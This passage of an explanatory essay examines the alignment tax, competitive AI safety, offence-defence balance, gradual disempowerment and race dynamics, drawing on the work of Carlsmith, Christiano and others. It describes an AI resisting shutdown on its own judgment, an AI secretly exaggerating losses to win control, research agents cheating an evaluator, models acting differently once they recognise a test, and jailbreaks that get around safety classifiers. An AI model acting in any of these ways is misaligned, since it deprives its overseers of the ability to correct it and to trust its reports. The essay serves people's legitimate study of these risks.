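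Badly designed restrictions could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. If a government imposed a costly pause and no danger became visible, voters might oppose a better-designed one later, when the need was greater.

Carlsmith also worries about an "overhang", a build-up of progress that takes effect suddenly when restraint ends. If algorithms kept improving during a two-year halt at the rate in the 2024 estimate, the same chips could do the work of eight times as many by the end. Developers who rushed to use all of that progress at once would skip the intermediate systems they could have used to test their safety methods, and society would have less time to adapt. Standards for each level of capability would reduce this danger by letting developers use the progress in steps, but if the agreement collapsed, the careful developers could face the sudden jump and a renewed race at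 the same time.

### How cheaper safety helps restraint

The higher the alignment tax, the longer an agreement has to last. Suppose a careful developer has a three-month lead and its rival voluntarily spends four months on safety, which gives the developer seven months for safety work without an agreement. If the work takes 12 months, the agreement has to last at least five months. If it takes five years, the agreement has to last at least 53 months. By the estimate above, a secret project with more than 1% of the leaders' computing power could catch up before a 53-month agreement ended.

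A lower tax also makes cheating less rewarding. If safety rules delay each new model by a year, a country that secretly ignores them can gain up to a year on its rivals each time. With a one-month delay, it can gain only a month. Countries might then accept less intrusive inspections, because a missed violation would do less harm. This adds to Christiano's argument that agreement becomes easier as safety becomes more efficient.

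For these reasons, technical research is valuable even to someone who expects safe AI to remain uncompetitive in an open race. Some advocates of restraint would abandon this research and work only for an international ban. Carlsmith accepts that focusing on a ban makes more sense for anyone highly confident that humanity can survive only if the ban lasts for decades. He doesn't think that confidence is justified, and he expects technical work to matter in many realistic futures, with or without substantial restraint.

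## Whether even fully competitive safety would prevent loss of control

If technical research succeeded completely, a careful developer's AI would be as capable as a reckless rival's and would cost no more. Humans might still lose control. A small rogue AI might do damage that a much larger safe AI can't prevent, and people might give up their power without any AI having to take it.

### Matching a rogue AI's strategy

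Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption connects equal capability with human influence. The assumption is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that would gain them about as much flexible influence. Flexible influence, such as money or computers, is useful for many different goals. People need it because they don't yet know exactly what they want the far future to be like.

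Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. The humans can divide into 99 groups with 1% each. If their AI is as good as the unaligned one, every group can do whatever the unaligned AI does. None of the 100 players has an advantage, so each can expect to end up with 1% of the influence, and the humans together can expect 99%. The humans could do even better by cooperating to shut down the unaligned AI. The same reasoning works for any division, so humans who start with half of the resources can expect to keep half.

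An expected share of 99% can still leave a serious risk, however. If the players divide influence, the unaligned AI gets about 1% and humans stay in control. If one player takes everything, each of the 100 has a 1% chance of being that player, including the unaligned AI. Its chance would be 50% if it had started with half of the resources. Full competitiveness makes the two sides equally effective with the resources they have, but it doesn't limit how much the unaligned AI has.

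The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from a proof about symmetrical games in which an extra move never hurts. The second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any move and then use that same strategy. Real competition isn't symmetrical, and Christiano discusses 11 ways the assumption might fail.

The most obvious problem is that the humans' AI may be worse. If safety makes an AI less capable, people can't use it to copy a strategy that depends on the missing abilities. Fully competitive safety would solve this problem but leave most of the others.

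People also spend much of what they have on living well now, whereas an unaligned AI might save everything for later. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage for the AI. If the humans in the example saved half of their resources for the long term and the AI saved everything, the AI's share of the long-term resources would rise from 1% to about 2%. It would stay there as long as both sides invested equally well and people never spent their savings. Wei Dai objects that even a one-time loss could deprive people of much of what they value, if on careful reflection they would wish they had cared more about the long term.

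Humans are also easier to hurt than AIs. An unaligned AI could start a pandemic or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and people would gain nothing by doing the same, because the AI doesn't breathe or get sick. People would also have to obey laws, settle disputes among themselves and decide what they were trying to achieve, while the AI could act at once. Christiano is particularly worried that some people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because doing so seemed wise at the time.

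Christiano meant the assumption as a premise for arguments of the form "if people can match an unaligned AI's strategy, this way of building AI will turn out all right", not as a fact. Someone could still reasonably reject it because it has so many exceptions, but in these arguments the exceptions serve as a list of problems to solve, only some of which are about how AI works.

### Safe AI that inherits human mistakes

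Wei Dai's main objection is that an AI that is safe because it defers to people could lose to an unaligned AI even if the two are equally intelligent. Christiano wants AI to be corrigible, which means roughly that it keeps its users informed and in control and lets them correct it. But users make mistakes. If a user insists on a poor plan and the AI respects that, it will do worse than an unaligned AI that pursues its own goal with superhuman planning. Users may also turn down a good plan because they can't understand it.

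Christiano replies that an AI can defer to people without following their particular business ideas. An owner who says "start a car company" really wants to make money and remain in control of the company and its profits. More generally, the owner wants influence they can use for whatever turns out to matter. The AI could then choose any industry and any resources that an unaligned AI would choose. Christiano expects the aligned AI to use everything the unaligned AI knows when judging which resources are useful.

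Wei Dai suspects that this reply relies on two meanings of "short-term preferences". Christiano wrote about safety in terms of an AI that learns narrow preferences, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, but when he defends competitiveness he uses the phrase to cover acquiring influence by any means the owner would approve of. People could easily supervise an AI that only satisfied narrow preferences, but it could not compete with a rogue AI. An AI trusted to acquire influence would be much harder to supervise.

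Christiano answers that he meant the narrow methods for one step of training, not as the whole system. He says that by "preferences" he means what people would want after careful reflection. Following such preferences makes the AI more competitive, but it also changes what deference involves. If a user tries to switch the AI off, it might resist because it believes the user would, on reflection, want it to keep running. An older definition of corrigibility, from MIRI, requires the AI to accept being switched off.

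Christiano expects that an AI that understands people well and knows how uncertain it is will be right on average in the rare cases where it resists the off switch. The user would have no easy way to check whether it was right, because a rogue AI could give the same explanation. Developers could avoid the problem by making the AI obey the switch and wait to carry out each major plan until people understand it, but their safety method would then not be fully competitive in the strict sense.

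### When attack is cheaper than defence

Copying a rogue AI's strategy doesn't help much if the AI's goal is to destroy things that people want to keep. The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to do harm with a technology to those needed to prevent that harm. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) traces the term to military studies, where it refers to how much each side has to invest to win.

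A simple model shows why the balance matters more than a modest safety tax. Suppose a rogue AI controls a fraction a of the world's resources, people with safe AI control the rest, and each dollar of attack costs k dollars to block. The safe AI is a fraction e as efficient as the rogue one, so e is 1 if there is no safety tax. People can block every attack as long as e(1 − a) is at least ka, which means that a can be no larger than

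e / (e + k).

| Cost of blocking $1 of attack | Largest share a rogue AI can have, with no safety tax | Largest share if safe AI is half as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 91% | 83% |
| $1 | 50% | 33% |
| $10 | 9% | 5% |
| $1,000 | 0.1% | 0.05% |

If defence takes 1,000 times as many resources as attack, removing a tax that halves the safe AI's efficiency raises the tolerable share of resources held by unaligned AI only from 0.05% to 0.1%. Christiano's unaligned AI, with 1% of the resources, could still do harm that nobody could block. People could contain it only if defence took at most 99 times as many resources as attack.

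Real conflicts don't have a single k. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that the biggest misconception about the subject is that there is one overall balance. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several things the term can refer to, including how tempted countries are to attack, how much damage they do, and how easily a small country can threaten a large one. Cheap hacking tools could favour attackers by making break-ins much more common, without giving anyone the means to conquer a country.

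Most of the recent evidence is about hacking. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research on attackers who hide new flaws in proposed software fixes. In that research, attacking costs about a thousandth as much as defending, and automated checks catch only about 62% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 38% chance of getting past the checks, five attempts would have a 91% chance of getting at least one flaw through. Human reviewers might still catch it, but they are the expensive part of the defence.

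AI helps attackers partly by reducing what they lose when an attack fails. According to *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), attacks that seldom succeed can still be profitable when an attacker can attempt them on a massive scale. But the attacker in that paper is a criminal looking for money, who can live off a few careless victims. A rogue AI that wants to take over has to defeat the best-defended organisations as well.

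Defenders can use AI too. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* summarises research by Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to leave people with more products to defend, and more complicated ones. He thinks AI may also speed up the discovery of flaws but could help people design systems with fewer of them. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* accepts that defensive AI might restore the balance between attackers and defenders in the long run, though attackers can trick it, for example by hiding instructions in the text it reads.

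There is less evidence outside computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it, and adds that researchers have many open questions about how to shift the balance towards defence. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* is much more optimistic. It argues that military technology tends to settle on a few good solutions, so everyone ends up with the same weapons and nobody has much reason to expect to win a fair fight. It also points out that biological weapons are hard to make and that pandemics are rare.

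This history is less reassuring about rogue AI than about human enemies. People who start wars usually hope to live in the world they win, which discourages them from ruining it. An AI that didn't need farmland or clean air could use weapons that would be useless to a human conqueror because they destroy both.

The law may also constrain defenders. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025), a post written partly with AI, considers whether AI that obeys its owners could stop a rogue AI capable of taking over. The owners of a defensive AI are liable for what it does. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can't legally break into someone else's. An AI police force would have to wait for a crime and stay within its own borders, and an AI army that acted abroad could start a war. The rogue AI, though, could copy itself onto any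 server it managed to hack and pay people with stolen money.

Defenders who obey the law have advantages of their own, such as public trust, workers and help from the authorities. But the restrictions on them don't depend on how well their AI is aligned. A government could lift some of these restrictions by giving defensive AI broader powers, though otto.barten and Martin warn that those powers might threaten people.

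otto.barten and Martin suggest combining several imperfect defences, so that each catches some of what the others miss. How well this works depends on whether an attacker must get past all the defences or only one. An attack that has to defeat three independent defences, each of which stops it 90% of the time, succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But an attacker that needs to win in only one of three areas, such as hacking, biology or control of weapons, has about a 27% chance of success if each area is 90% secure. They conclude that the balance between attack and defence remains uncertain, so a world with many AI developers might face an existential threat even after someone has solved alignment.

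One commenter on their post thinks such defences could work against AI at roughly human level but not against a superintelligence that invents new strategies. In that case, the defences would provide months or years of extra safety. This would fall short of permanent protection, but it could meet Carlsmith's looser standard if safe superintelligence arrived in time to improve the defences.

### Values that are a disadvantage in themselves

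In the talk "Can goodness compete?", Carlsmith assumes that developers have solved these technical problems and asks what could still go wrong. He separates the work people want done from the values that direct it. A parent who hires a security guard does none of the guarding, but the guard still works to protect what the parent cares about. He is sure that human workers can't compete with AI in the long run, but he leaves open whether human values can, because AI workers could still pursue them.

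Some values might make the people who hold them less competitive, even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted. An owner who refuses to lie or steal has fewer strategies than one who doesn't. Someone who wants to protect fragile human bodies has a weakness that others lack, and someone who stops to reflect on what is right may lose time to a rival who never does. Carlsmith counts these as another kind of alignment tax. Technical research can't remove this tax, because it comes from the values themselves, not from the difficulty of getting an AI to follow them.

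He is more hopeful about races that waste everyone's resources. If two countries are building weapons that neither wants, both gain by agreeing to stop. His hardest case is AIs that want growth for its own sake, whose values he calls "locust-like". Such AIs might burn most of a new galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. No one who wanted the galaxy for something else, even making paperclips, would do this.

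If the waste let locusts grow by 1% more than everyone else at each step, their holdings relative to everyone else's would double after about 70 steps. Once no unclaimed space remained, they would have to take territory from someone to keep this up, so the result would again depend on whether attack took fewer resources than defence. A commenter on the talk thinks defence is about 80% likely to have the advantage in space. Carlsmith, who says he is no expert on the physics, is surprised at how confident some people are about this.

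The same commenter mentions a worse possibility, vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space that would spread and destroy everything it reached. If someone with few resources could set it off, those with good values would not be safe even if they controlled 99% of the resources, because they would have to prevent every attempt.

During the discussion, an audience member proposed tolerating every set of values except locust-like ones. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem easier if only a narrow range of values had a dangerous advantage, but he thinks people also need to check the other possibilities. He also warns against assuming that a world of locusts would be worthless, since they would have to be highly intelligent to build spaceships and might be conscious. Still, he thinks such a world could quite plausibly be terrible, so he doesn't want to leave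 the outcome to competition.

Locusts could win without anyone losing control in Carlsmith's sense. If people wanted growth above everything and built AI that pursued it faithfully, the AI would not be rogue and both safety standards would be met, even though almost everyone alive today might hate the resulting future.

### Giving power away

People with ordinary values could also lose their power even if every AI behaved as its owner intended. The position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that AI could permanently disempower humanity without a sudden jump in capability or a revolt, as institutions came to need people less and less.

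A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it were funded by taxes on AI profits instead, it would have little incentive to represent them. AI could also give the government far more influence over what people read and believe, which might make it harder for them to organise. Companies that no longer needed workers or human managers would have less reason to consider their interests. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designer's intentions isn't enough to stop people losing influence in these ways, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so.

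Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could lead people to hand control to AI. A company that replaces a manager with an AI works faster or saves money, and any company that refuses falls behind. Each decision looks sensible, but after enough of them people can no longer steer the economy. Fully competitive safety wouldn't slow this process and might even speed it up, because a company that trusts its AI completely has one less reason to keep a person in charge.

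*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a similar problem. In the version used for calculations, imperfectly aligned AI can remain good for people as long as human productivity grows as fast as the AI's capability. According to the paper, if AI instead stays a tool, the same analysis applies to the people who control it, and everyone else depends on how much those people care about them. Laws that protect humans may fail once the cost of breaking them is small compared with what the AI can produce.

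*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, questions whether handing over decisions to AI is bad, because humans are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and an aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation. It also argues that people will be able to see a gradual problem develop, understand it better than they do now, and use powerful AI to fix it. Its rough guess is that gradual disempowerment is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

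The second point is stronger, but it assumes people will still have some power when they notice the problem. Defenders of the gradual argument answer that most AI will serve companies and governments, whose interests may match ordinary people's less closely than they appear to. A citizen who asks an AI adviser how to regain influence over the state could find that its rules forbid it to help with anything that might destabilise the government.

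Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection, that these scenarios leave out resistance. In them, every feedback loop makes the problem worse, and society drifts towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička thinks people would interpret what was happening to them, organise, and change its course, as they have with earlier technologies. This makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't make the future safe, because Jedlička also expects major social conflict, which might begin before the most advanced AI exists.

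Hendrycks and colleagues count gradual disempowerment as loss of control. Under Carlsmith's narrower definition it usually isn't, because he excludes voluntary handovers. If he included them, a society that knowingly chose to be governed by AI would count as having lost control in the same way as one that a rogue AI had conquered.

The boundary is less clear when people hand over power under pressure. Suppose a bank's directors let an AI make all its loans because the bank would otherwise go bankrupt. They might not call the choice voluntary, but the pressure comes from other banks, and no AI has gone rogue. If the AI had persuaded them by secretly exaggerating the losses they faced, which nobody intended it to do, the handover would be part of a loss of control.

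A handover also doesn't have to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost their influence over important decisions and have no realistic way ever to regain it. Dependence on AI or a temporary transfer of decisions isn't enough. A country could therefore let AI run its courts for ten years without being permanently disempowered, provided that voters could still replace the AI and there were people able to do the work.

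Neither of Carlsmith's standards rules out voluntary handovers, even permanent ones, so humans could give up all control in a world that met both. Someone who adopted the wider definition of loss of control, which includes such handovers, would have to add the competitive disadvantage of keeping people in charge to the alignment tax. They might find that no current safety method is designed to reduce that disadvantage.

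### Unnecessary, insufficient or both

Even with the narrow definition, fully competitive safety could be more than humans need, or not enough. The model of attack and defence shows when each would be true. Suppose again that a rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and that existing safety methods make safe AI half as efficient as the rogue one.

People can defend themselves with the half-efficient AI if blocking each dollar of attack costs up to about $50, so fully competitive safety is unnecessary in that case. If blocking costs more than $99, even AI with no safety tax can't protect them, so fully competitive safety is insufficient. Removing the tax changes the outcome only if the cost is between these two figures. The real thresholds are unknown, and a larger tax would widen the range in which removing it mattered.

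Fully competitive safety can also be both unnecessary and insufficient in the same world. If blocking a dollar of attack cost $1,000, no improvement in the safe AI's efficiency could by itself protect people from a rogue AI with 1% of the resources. But if governments kept advanced chips away from reckless developers and limited the rogue AI to 0.04% of the resources, a safe AI half as efficient as the rogue one would be good enough. How long governments could maintain that limit would depend on how quickly reckless developers caught up.

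Adequately competitive safety can't fall short in this way, but it can be impossible to achieve. With a rogue AI at 1% and a cost of $1,000, even a tax of zero would be too high, so no safety method could meet the standard until someone limited the rogue AI's resources or made defence cheaper.

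## How much safety costs in practice

The half-efficient AI in the last example is hypothetical. Researchers testing safety methods on real models have measured drawbacks ranging from about 1% more computing power to the loss of half a model's accuracy on reasoning tests. Most of these methods are meant to stop people from using AI to do harm, so the figures are only indirect evidence about rogue AI.

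According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), Askell and colleagues were the first to study the alignment tax, in 2021, and their work indicated that safety-trained models may be weaker than raw ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes later findings that models lost some of their abilities when trained on human feedback, and that merging models could reduce the loss. Since 2025, much of the work has been on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

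### Reasoning models that lose accuracy

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested three openly available reasoning models of the same size, all built from the same general-purpose model. Learning to reason had made them better at maths and science but also more willing to answer harmful questions. The researchers then trained each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. In one version of the training, the refusals followed a short, fixed thought, and in the other they followed long chains of reasoning.

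One of the models, s1.1-32B, averaged 63% on three maths and science tests before this safety training and gave harmful answers to 60% of the safety test questions. Training on the short refusals cut harmful answers to under 1%, but accuracy fell to 32%, below the original model's score before it was trained to reason. Training on the long examples reduced accuracy less, to 56%, and cut harmful answers to 31%.

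On GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions at PhD level, the three models did as follows:

| Model | Before safety training | After short refusals | After long examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6% correct, 60.4% harmful | 35.4% correct, 0.8% harmful | 51.5% correct, 30.8% harmful |
| DeepSeek32B | 55.6% correct, 50.7% harmful | 40.4% correct, 6.3% harmful | 54.5% correct, 42.1% harmful |
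| LIMO32B | 49.5% correct, 29.5% harmful | 34.8% correct, 1.2% harmful | 41.4% correct, 30.5% harmful |

Training on the long examples lowered DeepSeek32B's accuracy by only about one point, but DeepSeek32B also gained the least safety of any model that became safer. LIMO32B lost eight points and became no safer. So a model can lose accuracy without becoming safer, and a small loss may only mean that the training had little effect.

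Huang and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek32B lost so little because a related DeepSeek model had written the long examples, so the examples resembled its own reasoning. The researchers who created those examples had reported that training on them could even improve reasoning on some tests. Huang and colleagues found that it worsened reasoning on all three of their tests, although one of them, AIME24, has just 30 problems, so the ten points that s1.1-32B lost on it amount to only three problems.

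These are losses of performance, separate from the time spent on training. Training took eight chips about ten minutes with the short refusals and 15 minutes with the long examples. A developer who considered only training time would have chosen the short refusals, which reduced s1.1-32B's accuracy by more than four times as much as the long examples did.

Companies can probably do better than this. Huang and colleagues say their procedure, which trains for reasoning first and safety afterwards, simplifies real production. DeepSeek says it trained R1 for harmlessness and reasoning together in its second stage.

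### Methods that reduce the loss

Several research groups have tried to make models safer without weakening their reasoning. According to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, one method freezes the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning while the rest learns to refuse. Another uses examples designed to activate what the model already knows about safety. A third group found a better trade-off with shorter chains of reasoning, which seems to conflict with the finding that short refusals damaged s1.1-32B. Length alone may not explain the difference, since Huang and colleagues' short examples also used the same thought every time.

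*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes three stages. The model first learns to think about safety in its reasoning, then the developers select training questions of moderate difficulty, and finally they reward the model for answers that they can check automatically. The paper also defines the tax precisely. If J₀ is the model's reasoning performance before safety training and J is its performance afterwards, the tax is

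max(0, J₀ − J).

A method that improved reasoning would have a tax of zero by this definition, rather than a negative tax. The definition also compares the model only with an earlier version of itself, so it leaves out whatever a developer loses by rejecting a more powerful kind of model as unsafe.

### Teaching good behaviour earlier

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does little about an AI that seeks power for itself. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried to influence what a model does when it could deceive people, gather resources or avoid being shut down. This is much closer to Carlsmith's concern. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. For one model, about 1% of the training data was synthetic articles, stories and lectures in which an AI faces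 a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

The researchers then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. On questions that matched the synthetic text, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time and the model with the extra text chose it 9% of the time. On a second set of questions, for which they had written no matching text, the rates were 40% and 6%.

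After further training to turn the models into assistants, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests of general ability, and the one trained with the extra text averaged 45%. When the researchers added the text only near the end of the initial training, the average was 47%. Adding the text did not make the model worse at following instructions, but lowered its score on easy science questions from 85% to 74%.

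Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax, but four points out of 49 is about 8% of the score, which a company competing on benchmarks might not consider minimal. Some of the difference could also be chance, because each model took about 20,000 chip-hours to train and the researchers didn't have the resources to repeat the runs.

Creating the model can also require little extra training. The researchers got most of the benefit by adding half a billion tokens of the synthetic text after the main training, mixed with the same amount of ordinary text. A developer could therefore apply the method to an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

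The size of the safety benefit is less clear. Choosing between two written options is much easier than behaving well through days of work with real tools, and the researchers couldn't test the latter because the models were too weak. The model with the extra text also became slightly more misaligned during its assistant training. Tice and colleagues attribute this to standard safety data, which is mostly about dangerous or toxic requests. If protecting against misuse and rogue AI requires separate training for each, a developer who wants both protections may have to pay for both kinds of training.

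### The running cost of monitoring

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers add a cost every time someone uses a model. These additional AI systems check conversations for forbidden content, such as help with chemical weapons, and are trained to block it using a written list of rules. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 extra refusals.

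According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version of these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safety training) from 86% to 4.4%. But attackers could still split a harmful question into innocent-looking pieces or have the model disguise its answer. Anthropic's engineers first responded with a classifier that read both sides of the conversation together. It more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50% more computing power.

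A later version first screens every exchange with a simple probe, which looks for signs of harmful content in the internal data the model produces as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computation, and it passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the research paper on this version, reports that the system uses a fortieth of the computation needed to run the full classifier on every exchange.

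Anthropic estimates that the new system would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of its Claude Opus 4.0 model. During a month of use on another model, it refused 0.05% of harmless queries. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it and found one serious weakness.

In the example race, which uses invented numbers, a 23.7% increase in running costs causes a one-time delay of about 37 days for a developer, compared with less than two days for a 1% increase.

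Carlsmith wouldn't count either version as safety in his sense, because both protect against human misuse. A similar probe might detect a model that was planning to deceive its users. But engineers would need reliable examples of such planning to build one, and a capable rogue AI would have a reason to hide the signs. The 1% figure is good evidence that monitoring can add very little overhead once developers know what to look for.

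### Letting AI do the research

AI may be able to do some of the research needed to find cheaper safety methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to correct one fault at a time in small open models. The ten faults included flattery, deception, power seeking and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and got a score from a separate evaluator.

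The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in maths, general knowledge or following instructions. The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test that the agents never saw, and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Because the evaluator rejected methods only for losses too big to be noise, the experiment shows that developers can correct these faults without a large loss of ability, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

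For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to devise a method. They covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $130, excluding the chips used for training. One researcher working for eight hours at $150 an hour would cost $1,200.

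Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. A fairer test would let the humans revise their ideas too. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

In another trial, a weaker model worked on a stronger one, as would have to happen if each generation of AI is to help align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours writing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on around 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released model, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training. But Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose among more than 50 attempts,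 so the 65% score may overstate what it achieved.

Christiano asked whether AI would speed up alignment research as much as capability research. Chen and colleagues worry that it won't, because some serious faults may appear only when an AI works on its own for days. Their five agents each made about 30 attempts within two days. If each attempt took three days, the same search would take three months, while capability researchers might still get results within hours.

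Someone also has to check the agents' work. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of the attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by luck. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest agents could be dangerous too. Many judgements in alignment research, such as whether good behaviour in a test predicts good behaviour elsewhere, have no clear right answer. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

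The agents may also make similar mistakes, because copies of one model share the same training. Suppose two studies each have a 5% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous AI. Both will be wrong one time in 400 if their errors are independent, but it could be one time in 20 if the same misunderstanding causes both errors. At $4 an hour, developers can afford a great many studies, but they may learn much less from the hundredth than from the first.

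### Whether customers pay for safety

Some safety work may earn back what developers spend on it. Rinehart argues that competition has encouraged alignment research. He points out that scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable, and says that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI made progress but xAI did not. He also quotes Jan Leike, who now leads alignment work at Anthropic, on finally having "an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score researchers can improve by trial and error.

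This is evidence that companies have better tools, but not that customers pay for the results. The best evidence that they do is in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* (Kahn, 2025). Amodei told Kahn that businesses value trust and reliability. A manager at the software company Salesforce said its customers, particularly in finance and health care, had pushed it towards Anthropic because they thought its model was more secure. If safety work brings in more revenue than it costs, that part of the alignment tax is negative.

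But Kahn also reports that Anthropic won business customers largely because its models did their tasks better, especially programming, and that most companies would pay more for even a slight gain in accuracy. Even if such customers like safety, they would probably not accept losing seven points of accuracy for it, as s1.1-32B did after the milder form of safety training.

Customers also can't reward safety work on faults they can't see. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million either on making its model invent fewer facts or on studying whether a more powerful version would resist shutdown. The first project will increase sales and the second probably won't, so competition favours the first, even if the second does far more to prevent a loss of control. The company's safety work as a whole could then have a negative tax while the part that protects against rogue AI only added expense.

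Published audits could reveal some hidden faults to buyers, but they would also give developers a reason to train for the audit. A model that learns to recognise when it is being tested can score well and behave differently afterwards. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the larger models better at recognising tests, but a company under pressure to release might not be so strict. Rinehart acknowledges that the trend of 2025 may not continue at much higher capability.

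### Superintelligence and delay

Measurements on today's models don't show how the cost of safety will grow as models become more capable. Huang and colleagues tested models of only one size, as did Tice and colleagues. Chen and colleagues checked whether their methods still worked on larger models but didn't estimate how the cost changed. Researchers would have to measure the cost of the same degree of safety at many levels of capability to find an exponent of the kind Canale proposes, and superintelligence would still be far beyond the range of their data.

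Researchers would also need to know when a method had succeeded. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nobody can safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers have to rely on indirect signs, such as tests of honesty. If they can't tell whether a superintelligence is safe, they can add up what they spent but can't tell how much it cost to make it safe.

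The figures also leave out delay. The ten minutes of refusal training do not include the weeks that a company may spend testing a model or deciding whether to release it. Anthropic took about a year to reduce what its classifiers added to running costs from 23.7% to about 1%. In the race with invented numbers, a developer that held back its model until the cheaper version was ready would have lost three doublings, roughly ten times the loss from using the expensive version immediately. In the same race, a six-week delay like the one Amodei announced would set a developer back about as far as a permanent 27% increase in running costs.

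## How competitors behave when safety costs them ground

A developer that could withstand a six-week delay may still refuse one if it expects its rivals to keep going. Researchers have modelled this choice since at least 2013, and in 2026 several AI companies had to make it.

### Why teams in a race cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, so complete safety lowers the score by one point. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

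A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and if e is 0, it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But with probability 1/n the team would have won anyway, and then it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when s × e/µ = 1/n, so every team settles on

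s = µ/(e × n),

or on complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With µ = 2 and e = 1, two teams choose complete safety. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five is less likely to win by playing safe, so it has less to lose by cutting corners.

The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| What teams know about capability | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
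|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Teams that know only their own capability take risks when they are weak, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its safety depends on its margin over the runner-up. With e = 1, a margin of 0.3 points allows a safety level of only 0.3.

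More teams usually make the race more dangerous. But when µ is 6, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the risk falls from about 2% with two teams to 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

The model can also show how low the alignment tax, the points a team loses by being completely safe, has to be. Halving this tax from one point has the same effect as doubling µ. For five teams with e = 1 and no information, the risk disappears once the tax is 0.4 points or less. If everyone's capability is public, a tax of 0.4 points still leaves a 39% risk, and the tax has to fall to about 0.04 points to reduce the risk to 5%. So a fairly large tax can be adequate when teams can't see one another's progress, but safety has to be close to fully competitive when they can.

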